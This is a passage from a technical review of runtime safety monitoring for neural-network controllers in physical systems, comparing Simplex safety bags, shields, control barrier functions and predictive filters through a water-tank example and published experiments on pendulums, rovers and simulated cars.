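Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, developed an observer of this type for systems that contain neural networks. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, extended it to systems with disturbances and measurement noise within known bounds. They count a state as safe only if the whole interval lies in the safe set. Otherwise its safety is undefined, because either the system is in danger or the interval is too wide to tell. A safety bag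 has to treat an undefined state as a reason to switch. Lan and colleagues tested the observer on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and left the choice of remedial action to future work.

Both designs use the network's weights to calculate the highest and lowest commands it might issue. A safety bag can use the actuator's physical limits instead. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only a correct bound on Gu(k), but the interval is wider and the monitor intervenes earlier. In the simulation by Lan and colleagues, a tight bound on the network's commands revealed a small actuator fault that a looser bound missed. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also builds the network's weights into its observer, and tests it on a simulation of a vehicle's sideways control.

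On the tank, a monitor can get some of the same benefit by comparing each reading with the one before. A reading of 3.65 m means the true level is at most 3.70 m, so one second later it can be at most 3.725 m. If the gauge then shows 3.69 m, that reading alone would allow a level of up to 3.74 m, but the monitor can keep the smaller maximum of 3.725 m. If the gauge instead shows 3.80 m, the true level would have to be at least 3.75 m, which is impossible under the assumptions. Either the gauge is faulty or water is entering faster than the engineers thought, and the monitor should switch in both cases.

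### Handing control back

The timing condition allows the monitor to return control as soon as the fallback has brought the system back into B, but this can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. On the tank, the fallback closes the valve when the reading reaches 3.775 m. When the reading falls to 3.77 m, the network gets control back and opens the valve again. Frequent switching wears out the valve, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that it can also make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

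According to Wheatman and colleagues, some early Simplex systems avoided the problem by staying with the safe controller until somebody reset them by hand. This is simple, but one brief excursion can leave the plant without its better controller for hours. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) presents automatic return as a way to minimize this loss of performance.

The usual solution is to return control to the learned controller at a stricter limit than the one that triggers the switch. In *SOTER*, the monitor returns control only from an inner set of states, from which no command can take the robot out of R within 2Δ. The learned controller then keeps control for at least one cycle. The programmer chooses Δ and the inner set. A shorter cycle makes the system less conservative and gives the learned controller more time in charge, but it can increase the number of switches.

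For the tank, the gap between the two limits has to exceed 10 cm, because the gauge error can change from 5 cm too low to 5 cm too high while the level stays the same. Suppose the monitor switches to the fallback at a reading of 3.775 m and returns control at 3.00 m. The true level is then at most 3.05 m at the return and at least 3.725 m at the next switch. Even with the valve fully open, the water takes 27 s to rise that far. If consumers draw 0.01 m³/s, it takes more than two minutes to fall again.

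*SOTER* also requires the safe controller to bring the system into the inner set within a finite time, so that the learned controller always gets control back. The tank doesn't meet this requirement on a night when nobody draws water. It remains safe, because the safety proof doesn't use the requirement, but the old logic stays in control until morning.

A minimum waiting time can also slow the alternation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* bases it on how long the system needs to settle under the fallback. Jäger and colleagues instead wait until the robot is inside the ellipsoid around its path, or a slightly smaller copy. In their simulations, shrinking the ellipsoid by up to 20% made no systematic difference, which they attribute to the distance between the ellipsoid and the switching boundary.

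Wheatman and colleagues tested a state monitor on a simulated grid of traffic lights. The monitor switched from the learned controller to a fixed timetable when the cars' average speed fell below 4 m/s. It switched back once the speed was above 5 m/s and at least 60 s had passed. In five minutes of traffic that the learned controller handled badly, the system with this monitor alone still alternated between the two, because the timetable kept improving the traffic enough for the monitor to switch back. The cars averaged 4.66 m/s, compared with 3.42 m/s under the learned controller alone and 5.90 m/s under the timetable. Adding a simulation that predicted the average speed from recent traffic raised the average to 5.06 m/s, because the system switched earlier and stayed with the timetable.

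### What happens when the bound is wrong

To check the timing condition, engineers need to understand the plant rather than the network. They need to know how fast any combination of command and disturbance can move the system towards danger, how long the monitor takes to react, and what the fallback does once it takes over. If any of these estimates is too optimistic, the monitor can act too late even when it works as designed.

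Suppose the water company raises the supply pressure and the tank's maximum inflow increases from 0.05 to 0.06 m³/s. The level can now rise by 6 cm while the monitor reacts and by another 15 cm while the valve closes. With the gauge reading 5 cm too low, the water would reach 4.035 m, and about 70 litres would spill over the rim. If the maximum inflow stays at 0.05 m³/s but the valve has become stiff and takes 15 s to close, about 125 litres would spill. If the valve sticks open, the fallback needs another way to stop the flow.

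For the car, the critical figure is tyre grip. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², a car that starts to react 43 m from an obstacle still hits it at about 14 m/s.

The delivery robot shows how much a real machine's behavior can depart from a calculated guarantee. Its monitor uses the proposed command to predict where the robot will be, and switches if that state isn't recoverable. Jäger and colleagues first tested it in 4,000 simulated runs, using the same equations from which they had calculated the recoverable sets. In each run, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one control cycle (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within its 1 m limit, and the largest deviation was 0.98 m.

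On the real robot, the same setting allowed deviations between 5.4 and 11.4 m. The equations assume that the robot reaches any commanded speed and turning rate immediately, and they leave out wheel slip. With a prediction of 0.5 s, the robot stayed within the limit when it had a single fallback, but slightly exceeded it in two of three tests in which the monitor could switch between two fallbacks. Only a prediction of 0.75 s kept every deviation below 0.69 m. Jäger and colleagues found these settings by trial. They propose including slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the original calculation, so that the margin would again follow from a proof.

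Other extensions of Simplex address such errors directly. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* describes L1-Simplex, whose fallback estimates how far the plant differs from its model and compensates for the difference. It also describes Net-Simplex, which adjusts the recoverable region for delays in a communication network. Both still need a limit on the size of the error or the delay. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, deals with physical failures, which can change a system's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

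The guarantee also assumes that the monitor runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that it holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. In the tank, the water rises another 2.5 cm for each second of delay, so if the monitor freezes for ten seconds, the water rises by more than the distance between the switching point and the rim.

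## Comparison with other runtime assurance schemes

A safety bag that monitors effects checks only what the learned controller's commands do to the plant. Most other runtime assurance schemes examine the commands themselves, so they can stop a dangerous one before it takes effect. But their designers have to know more about how the plant responds to each command, and the plant has to keep responding that way.

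Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe runtime assurance with a single function. It takes the current state x and the command u_des that the main controller wants, and returns the command u_act that the actuators receive:

u_act = m(x, u_des)

The function should keep the system safe and otherwise change the command as little as possible. Effect monitoring bases the decision to intervene only on x.

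### A taxonomy of interventions

Hobbs and colleagues classify these mechanisms by three properties: whether they are explicit or implicit, zero-order or first-order, and latched or unlatched.

An explicit runtime assurance mechanism uses a safe set that engineers have calculated in advance, such as all tank readings up to 3.775 m. An implicit mechanism simulates the fallback controller in every cycle. It accepts a state if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small region of known safe states, such as those in which a vehicle is at rest. Simulation suits systems that are too complicated for anyone to calculate the full safe set. It also adapts more easily, because when the plant changes, engineers only have to update the simulation. But the longer the simulated path, the more an error in the measurements or the model distorts it.

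A zero-order mechanism chooses between ready-made commands, usually the learned controller's and the fallback's. A first-order mechanism uses derivatives to calculate how a command would change the safety margin, so it can adjust the command slightly instead of replacing it.

A latched mechanism keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the trigger clears. The tank's safety bag is explicit and zero-order. It is also latched, since it takes control at 3.775 m and returns it at 3.00 m.

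The taxonomy does not distinguish output monitoring from effect monitoring. In one of the tutorial's examples, the mechanism uses only the measured state to decide when to switch. In the tutorial's standard algorithm, the mechanism first calculates the state that the proposed command would produce, then tests that state. Hobbs and colleagues treat both as forms of Simplex, but the two can miss different faults.

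### Fixed limits on commands

The simplest output monitor compares each command with a fixed limit. This can't protect the tank. Even if the monitor limits the valve to a tenth open, the level rises by 0.25 cm per second when nobody draws water, and an empty tank overflows after about 27 minutes. A limit of one fifth open would work if consumers always drew at least 0.01 m³/s, because the valve can't deliver more than that at that opening. But the level could then never rise, so the tank could never refill.

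Fixed limits are more useful when a command is dangerous in itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a control input that would accelerate a vehicle hard enough to damage its structure. A monitor that acted only after measuring the acceleration might be too late to prevent the damage.

A doer/checker design extends the same idea. An unassured component, the doer, produces each command, and a simpler component built to a higher standard, the checker, decides whether to let the command through. The checker can apply rules that depend on the state, such as a smaller maximum opening at higher levels. For that rule, it needs a trustworthy level reading, as an effect monitor does.

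### Shields

Engineers can also compute the checker's rules instead of writing them by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield uses a simplified model of the plant with a finite number of states and actions.

For the tank, engineers might divide the level into narrow bands and the valve's range into a few settings. A program then treats safety as a game against the disturbances:

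1. It marks every state in which the tank overflows.
2. It marks every action that some disturbance could turn into a move to a marked state.
3. It marks every state in which all actions are marked.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The unmarked actions form a table of what the controller may do in each state. One version of the shield gives the controller the permitted actions before it chooses. Another lets the controller choose first and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one.

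The calculation behind a shield resembles the backward search for the recoverable set, but considers every available action instead of only the fallback's. The shield can therefore accept states from which the fallback would fail, as long as some other sequence of actions would succeed. Its rules can also cover sequences of events, such as a minimum time between valve movements. The guarantee depends on how well the simplified model represents the plant, and the number of states grows rapidly with each quantity added to the model.

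### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) measures the safety margin. It is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero at the edge. Suppose the plant changes at the rate dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)u, so that the effect of a command is proportional to its size. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

∇h(x)·(a(x) + b(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly near the edge, and not at all once it reaches zero. Ames and colleagues reviewed the theory in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (2019).

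If a command breaks the inequality, the filter finds the permitted command closest to it. Write the inequality as c(x) + d(x)u ≥ 0, where d = ∇h·b and c = ∇h·a + α(h). With only one such condition, and leaving the actuator's limits aside, the minimal correction is

u_act = u_des if c + d·u_des ≥ 0, and u_act = u_des − d'(c + d·u_des)/(dd') otherwise.

When there are several conditions or actuator limits, a computer finds the closest command by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, each cycle.

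On the tank, let h be the distance from the water to the rim in metres, and v the valve opening from 0 to 1. If nobody draws water, the margin shrinks at 0.025v metres per second. With α(h) = 0.1h, and ignoring gauge error and computer delay, the inequality becomes

0.025v ≤ 0.1h, or v ≤ 4h.

The valve may be fully open until the water is 25 cm below the rim, half open at 12.5 cm, and a tenth open at 2.5 cm. The factor of 0.1 comes from the valve's speed. If the valve stays at this limit as the water rises, the filter has to close it by up to a tenth of its range per second, which is as fast as it can move. A larger factor would let the water rise too quickly for the valve to close in time.

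A fallback that closes the valve at full speed could wait until the water was 12.5 cm below the rim. The barrier filter starts closing the valve earlier but does so gradually, so the network can keep adding some water. Hobbs and colleagues saw a similar difference in a simulation of a car approaching a wall, where the barrier filters were slightly more conservative than switching.

A barrier filter that uses a precalculated safe set doesn't need a fallback controller in normal operation, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend one in case the optimisation finds no permitted command. According to Jäger and colleagues, this can happen when safety conditions conflict or the actuators are too weak. They also describe constructing a valid barrier function h for a nonlinear system with actuator limits as an open problem. If the plant's response isn't proportional to the command, the optimisation becomes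 much harder, and engineers may be unable to guarantee that it finishes in time.

The two reviews disagree about whether these filters produce smooth commands. Hobbs and colleagues expect that they do, and present first-order methods as a way to avoid the abrupt changes that switching causes. Jäger and colleagues expect rapid, jerky corrections, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off, and give this as a reason to prefer Simplex. Both can be right. On the tank, the permitted valve opening changes smoothly with the true level, but a 5 cm error in the reading changes it by a fifth of the valve's range, so the filter passes any noise in the gauge on to the valve.

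Blending is another way to avoid abrupt changes. The system mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight as the state approaches the boundary:

u = (1 − σ(x))·c_AI(x) + σ(x)·c_old(x)

Blending mixes the commands of the learned controller and the fallback using a weight σ, which rises from 0 to 1. Because σ depends only on the state, blending can be a gradual form of effect monitoring. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If a car's learned controller steers left around an obstacle and its fallback steers right, an equal mixture steers the car straight into it. Proving that every mixture is safe also takes more work than proving that the fallback is safe.

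### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive safety filter looks for a whole sequence of commands. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, explains that this removes the need to construct a large safe set in advance. In each cycle, the filter solves a problem of this kind, shown here without disturbances:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖² over u₀, …, u_(N−1),

subject to x₀ = x(k), xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every xᵢ in S, every uᵢ in U, and x_N in S_f.

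The plan must start at the current state, stay safe for N steps and end in S_f, a set of states where engineers already know how to keep the system safe. For the tank, S_f can contain all states with the valve closed and the water below the rim. The filter carries out only the first command of the plan and then repeats the calculation.

Planning makes little difference on the tank, because no plan stops the inflow sooner than closing the valve at full speed. It can help a car much more, because a fallback that only brakes has to intervene while there is still room to stop, whereas a planner can allow the car to get closer if it finds a safe way around the obstacle. However, the planner has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle and needs a model that stays accurate over the whole plan.

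Other designs save computation by testing a fixed fallback instead of searching for the best plan. Model predictive shielding checks whether the fallback could still recover the system after one more step under the main controller. Gatekeeper follows the main controller's predicted path further and finds the latest safe moment to switch to the fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares these two methods with barrier filters that use a backup controller. It compares the set of states in which each filter stays inactive, since a larger set leaves the main controller more freedom.

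The original Simplex architecture requires a fallback that engineers have shown to be safe. Mehmood, Bak, Smolka and Stoller dropped this requirement in work that includes *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), and their design goes by the name Black-Box Simplex. It works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A backup controller proposes a sequence of further commands that should bring the system to a region known to be safe.
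3. A checker calculates where the command and the sequence would take the system.
4. If the whole path is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the sequence.
5. If it isn't, the system follows the sequence that it stored in an earlier cycle.

If the system starts with a stored safe sequence, it always has one available, even if the backup controller later fails to find another. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. On the tank, the stored sequence might be to close the valve over the next three seconds.

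Black-Box Simplex relaxes the second of Winther and Fredriksen's three claims, that the old logic can avoid the unsafe state once it has control. Engineers must instead show that the checker and its model are correct. The checker also has to finish in time. Jäger and colleagues note that such designs use the stored sequence after a timeout. This is safe but could happen often on a slow computer.

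### Checking the command and checking the model

All these filters assume that the plant will respond to a command as the model predicts. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex provides a way to check that assumption during operation. It starts with a model of the controller and the plant that engineers have proved safe, and derives conditions for the real system from the proof. Some conditions apply to the controller's commands and others to the observed behaviour of the whole system. In simplified notation, they differ from effect monitoring as follows:

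- **Command check:** (x(k), u(k)) is in K, the set of combinations of state and command that the proof covers.
- **Model check:** x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w) for some w in W.
- **Effect monitoring:** x(k+1) is in B.

Suppose the gauge is exact, the tank's valve is a tenth open, and the level rises 2 cm in one second, from 1.00 m to 1.02 m. The command check passes because a small opening is safe at that level, and effect monitoring passes because the tank is three-quarters empty. The model check fails because, in the model, that opening can raise the level by only 0.25 cm per second. The safety proof therefore no longer applies to the tank, even though the tank is in no danger.

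Gauge error makes a model check less sensitive. If the valve is fully open instead of a tenth open, the level rises 2.25 cm per second faster than it should. The gauge can read 5 cm too high at first and 5 cm too low later, and the first reading also leaves the true level uncertain, so in the worst case the check needs nine seconds to be certain of a fault. The fault can stay hidden for longer if consumers draw 0.045 m³/s, because the level then rises no faster than it would with the valve a tenth open and nobody drawing water.

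A safety bag can also use a model check to test the assumptions behind its switching boundary. The earlier comparison of successive tank readings was a simple check of this kind.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is a kind of input monitor, so it can respond before the network has even produced a command.

*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes two such detectors for a network that inspects welds on car axles at Renault. The network performs much worse if a photograph's brightness or blur falls outside certain ranges. The developers found these ranges by testing the network on altered photographs, and wrote rules that raise an alarm outside them. An independent evaluation found that the rules caught at least 90% of the photographs with medium or strong disturbances, but also raised many false alarms.

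The evaluation scored detectors on whether they flagged disturbed photographs, not on whether they caught the network's errors. A detector could therefore score perfectly and still accept a sharp, well-lit photograph that the network gets wrong.

Kaakai and Raffi focus mainly on persistent errors, because the systems they work on can usually tolerate a single wrong output. They propose checking the present value, the recent past for patterns such as oscillation, and the near future for dangerous trends. Distinguishing brief errors from persistent ones in the tank requires no such analysis, because one wrong command barely moves the level, but a long series of them brings it to the switching boundary.

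For a car, early warning matters more. If its camera image is too blurred to show pedestrians, an effect monitor that depends on the same camera can't detect the danger either. An input detector can make the car slow down before anyone steps into the road.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it watches | What model it needs | When it acts | What it lets through | Which faults it misses |
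|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command limits | Command | Only enough to set the limits | Before the command reaches the actuator | Any command within the limits | Commands that are wrong for the current state; actuator faults |
| Shield | State and proposed action | Finite model of the plant and its disturbances | Before the action | Any action after which the model can stay safe | Actuator faults and behaviour outside the model |
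| Control barrier filter | State and command | Equations for the plant's response, and a function h | Before the command, often gradually | Safe commands unchanged, others with the smallest correction | Actuator faults and behaviour outside the model |
| Predictive safety filter | State and command | Model that is accurate over the whole plan | Before the command | Any command that can begin a safe plan | Actuator faults and errors in the predicted path |
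| Black-Box Simplex | State, command and proposed backup sequence | Model of the path under both | Before the command | Any command followed by a sequence that passes the check | Actuator faults and errors in the predicted path |
| Model check | Successive states and the command between them | Plant model with limits on disturbances | After a measurable mismatch | Any behaviour that fits the model | Faults that look like normal disturbances |
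| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Data entering the network | Description of familiar data | Before or alongside the network's calculation | Any command based on familiar data | Wrong commands on familiar data; actuator faults |
| Effect monitoring | Measured state | Fastest possible change, and the fallback's ability to recover | After the effect, at the switching boundary | Any command while the state is inside the boundary | False measurements; changes faster than assumed |

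The filters in the table measure the state every cycle, so they may eventually detect the effects of an actuator fault. But by then it can be too late for the fallback to prevent an accident.

### Testing the freedom claim on the tank

Winther and Fredriksen claim that monitoring the state gives the AI the most freedom. This is true when state monitoring is compared with fixed rules, such as the earlier ban on wide valve openings above a certain level.

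It isn't true in comparison with an accurate model-based filter. Such a filter can pass a command u in state x if

Reach(x, {u}, W, T + d) ⊆ R.

The state monitor's timing condition is the same, except that U, the set of all possible commands, replaces the single command u. If every possible command leaves the system recoverable, the proposed one does too. An accurate filter with the same recoverable set and delays therefore passes everything the state monitor passes. It can also pass harmless commands in states where some other command would be dangerous.

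Suppose the tank's valve is a tenth open and the network commands it to stay there. The level rises by at most 0.25 cm per second. Over the two seconds that the system may need to measure and switch, this adds 0.5 cm. If the designers cautiously allow the full ten seconds for closing the valve, even though it has only a tenth of the way to go, that adds another 1.25 cm. After subtracting 5 cm for gauge error, the filter can allow a reading of

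4.00 − 0.05 − 0.005 − 0.0125 = 3.9325 m.

The state monitor acts later in the control cycle than the filter, after the command has had its effect, but it has to switch at a lower water level, 3.775 m, because it doesn't account for the valve being nearly closed. The filter lets the network use nearly 16 cm more of the tank's depth, or 315 litres.

Suppose a technician replaces the valve's motor and sets its input range incorrectly, so that a command to open the valve a tenth of the way opens it fully, though a command to close it still works. The network commands a one-tenth opening, and the filter calculates that this is safe up to 3.9325 m. When the reading reaches that limit, the fallback takes over, but the water rises by up to 5 cm during the delay and another 12.5 cm while the valve closes. With an accurate gauge and nobody drawing water, the level would reach 4.1075 m if the walls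 were high enough, so about 215 litres spill over the rim. Even if the gauge reads 5 cm too high and the fallback takes over at once, about 15 litres spill.

The state monitor switches at 3.775 m, and the water stays in the tank. The monitor's boundary assumes a fully open valve, so it remains valid despite the incorrect setting. Here effect monitoring gives the network less freedom but tolerates a fault between the command and its effect.

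A model check wouldn't necessarily keep the filter from failing. It may need nine seconds to detect a fully open valve, and the water rises 22.5 cm in that time. The check would help if the fault appeared while the tank was half empty, but not if the water was already a few centimetres below the filter's limit.

The state monitor described earlier that also measures the valve's position gives the controller most of the freedom the filter does, and it tolerates this fault. With the valve a tenth open, it can allow a reading of almost 3.93 m. If the incorrect setting makes the valve open further, the sensor detects this and the monitor lowers the limit. This works only if the sensor measures the valve itself, because a sensor that reports the commanded position would miss the fault, as the filter does.

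If the valve sticks open, both schemes fail unless the fallback has its own actuator, such as a second valve further up the supply pipe. If that second valve also takes ten seconds to close, it stops the flow in time when the state monitor switches at 3.775 m. It is too slow for a filter that intervenes only at 3.9325 m, because in the worst case the water would reach the rim in less than a second.

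### Combining the schemes

Checks on commands and checks on effects can each catch failures that the other misses. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, uses both for an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers accordingly. One check raises an alarm as soon as the estimated distance leaves a fixed range. Another raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10° for more than ten seconds. A switch can then replace the network with a simpler method of navigation or stop the aircraft.

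The range check reacts immediately to an absurd estimate, and the timed check ignores brief errors that the steering corrects. Neither would detect a plausible but wrong estimate if the heading error also came from the network. The monitor in this design can also take data from redundant sensors, which would let the heading check test the aircraft's actual movement.

Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*. Several different neural networks calculate commands, which the system combines by voting. A monitor receives both the sensor readings and the networks' commands, and switches to a simpler, safe controller if the commands seem dangerous or arrive too late. The networks run under a separate operating system without direct access to the actuators, so a crash or cyberattack in that system need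 not disable the safe controller.

An optional simulator runs copies of the networks on a model of the plant to predict problems. Switching early can keep the plant operating when a later switch might leave a shutdown as the only safe choice. But the simulator needs an accurate model and enough computing power to run the networks twice. Biondi and colleagues also place it outside the part of the system they expect engineers to certify, so safety can't depend on it.

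Biondi and colleagues think the monitor is probably the hardest part to design, because existing methods may not work for complex plants or may intervene so often that the networks are of little use. They suggest that a small neural network could serve as the monitor, since recognising a faulty command may be far simpler than calculating a correct one. Engineers might then be able to verify the small network completely, even if they can't verify the large ones.

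## Simulations and laboratory experiments

Several of the researchers who proposed running neural networks under a separate operating system, away from the actuators, have since built such a system and tested it on two real machines. Other groups have used simulations, where they can repeat a test thousands of times and let the controller crash.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put the network, the fallback controller and the monitor on one chip. They separated the network from the other two with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The fallback and the monitor run in the other, which alone can operate the motors. The network can only send that machine a command and wait for the monitor's decision.

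The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, which has a motor-driven horizontal arm and a pole that swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to move the arm to keep the pole upright. A small neural network learned to do this in simulation, and the fallback was a standard linear controller.

The pendulum's monitor is an effect monitor. Every 2 ms, it uses the measured angles and speeds to calculate x'Px, the Simplex measure of how far the state is from its target. The fallback takes over when this value reaches 1, and the network regains control once it drops below 0.1. The value grows with the square of the deviation, so the pendulum must first return to within about a third of the distance from the target to the boundary. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's commands stop arriving on time.

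In the recorded test, a hard push disturbed the pendulum and the network's response drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. Calculating x'Px never took more than 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control cycle, so the design needs the check for late commands.

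Nesti and colleagues say the monitor would have to test a predicted state to guarantee safety, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. When they simulated the fallback from points along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, it recovered the pendulum every time. The tank's designers calculated a margin for the monitor's delay, but the size of the pendulum's margin is unknown.

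The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20 m corridor with two bends. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scanned ahead and to both sides ten times a second. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s if an obstacle was in the outermost of three zones around the rover, and to 1 m/s if one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the innermost zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person released it. Measured distances trigger all three responses, but the first two adjust the network's command instead of replacing it, so the design combines effect monitoring with a simple filter.

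Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They then sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. At top speed, it travels 30 cm between lidar scans. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one scan. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's speed commands, which normally can't exceed 1 m/s. The rover weaved from side to side and the zones repeatedly slowed it down, but it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

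The corridor is only about 2 m wide, so Nesti and colleagues made the side zones small to avoid constant stops. They justified this on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The attack doubled the commands, so that justification also no longer applied, although the rover didn't hit a wall in the recorded run.

The results show that a state monitor on ordinary embedded hardware can keep up with a fast machine and recover from the particular disturbances tested. They are examples of individual runs, so they can't show how often the monitor would fail.

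### Retraining after an intervention

The network in these tests did not learn from being overruled. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) had earlier added retraining to the Simplex design. Its monitor simulates one time step under the network's proposed command and switches to the fallback if the predicted state is unrecoverable.

While the fallback controls the plant, the network continues to propose commands that have no effect. A training program uses them as follows:

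1. It takes the network's proposed command for the current state and adds some random variation.
2. It simulates the state that the command would have produced.
3. It assigns a large penalty if the fallback could not have recovered from that state, and an ordinary performance score otherwise.
4. It stores the result and updates the network.

The training data excludes the fallback's commands because the network might otherwise learn to imitate the fallback's cautious behaviour. Phan and colleagues found that retraining worked better when they kept the original training data and also collected samples while the network was in control.

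Phan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover needed up to 20 cm to brake, and the monitor required the nearest obstacle to be at least 21 cm further away than the current braking distance. They first trained the network for five million time steps, then ran the complete system from 10,000 starting points. The monitor intervened in 456 runs, and the fallback was in control for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced a retraining update.

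To measure the benefit of retraining, they tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting points and ended a run whenever the monitor would have intervened. This happened in 100 runs before retraining and 8 afterwards, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million steps of ordinary training, possibly because retraining concentrates on the states the rover actually visits. Progress was uneven. After 50,000 updates, the network triggered fewer interventions than at the start but ran out of time in 50 runs instead of 35.

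A second simulation used an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. The fallback turned the insulin pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the network too little. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained network in none.

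In both simulations, the monitor predicted the plant's behaviour with the same equations that simulated it, so the setup guaranteed that its interventions would work. The delivery robot that strayed several metres from its path shows what can happen when the equations and the machine differ. The rover's obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing.

Two of the researchers, Smolka and Stoller, later worked on Black-Box Simplex. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared training methods more broadly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, but left the retraining method to future work.

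### How further training can weaken the monitor

Retraining made interventions rarer in Phan and colleagues' simulations. With an imperfect monitor, safety also depends on whether the remaining dangerous situations are harder to handle. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this on a simulated car.

A neural network learned to drive by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of it, C1 to C5, during training. They paired each version with the same monitor, a conventional program that used lidar data to track objects ahead of the car. The monitor used an object's distance and relative speed to decide when to apply the emergency brakes. The network and the monitor shared no sensors.

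Each version drove 2,400 test scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. This shows directly whether the monitor would have prevented that crash.

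The monitor's coverage, c, is the share of crashes it prevents. If the car crashes r times per kilometre with the network alone, it crashes r(1 − c) times per kilometre with the monitor.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Default | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
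| Twice as many vehicles | C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The monitor made every version safer. At all four levels of traffic, C5 was the safest version without the monitor, but with it the car crashed more often under C5 than under C2. With twice as many vehicles, the extra training reduced crashes by 26% without the monitor and increased them by 18% with it. Coverage would have had to stay at about 66% for the two versions to be equally safe with the monitor.

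The tank example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network causes 100 dangerous rises in level a year. In 90 of them, it leaves the valve open too long, and the monitor prevents an overflow. In the other 10, it opens the valve during a pressure surge stronger than the designers assumed, and the monitor acts too late. Coverage is 90%. Further training then eliminates 80 of the ordinary mistakes but none of those during surges. Coverage drops to 50%, although there are still 10 overflows a year. If the new network also opens the valve more readily, and does so during 12 surges, dangerous rises fall from 100 to 22 a year but overflows increase from 10 to 12.

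A measured coverage therefore applies only to the version of the controller it was measured with. If Terrosi and colleagues had applied C2's coverage to C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual figure was 0.174. The same problem affects the 300 trials that could support a 99% success rate for the tank's safety bag, because retraining the controller changes the excursions those trials are supposed to represent.

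Winther and Fredriksen's argument that a controller behind a safety bag can continue to change depends on a guarantee that covers every possible command. The car's monitor had no such guarantee and missed about a quarter of the crashes even at the start, so the result with the car doesn't refute their argument. Even with such a guarantee, retraining the controller can change how often the plant meets conditions outside the guarantee's assumptions, such as the pressure surges.

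Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists and don't expect the numbers to apply to real cars. Even at its best, the simulated car crashed about once every three kilometres, and all five versions came from one training run. The monitor couldn't cause accidents, because Terrosi and colleagues disabled its brakes until two seconds before a crash. On a real road, unnecessary braking can lead to a rear-end collision, and the monitor's rate of false alarms doubled between C1 and C5 in the two levels with more vehicles.

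### Whether controllers come to depend on the monitor

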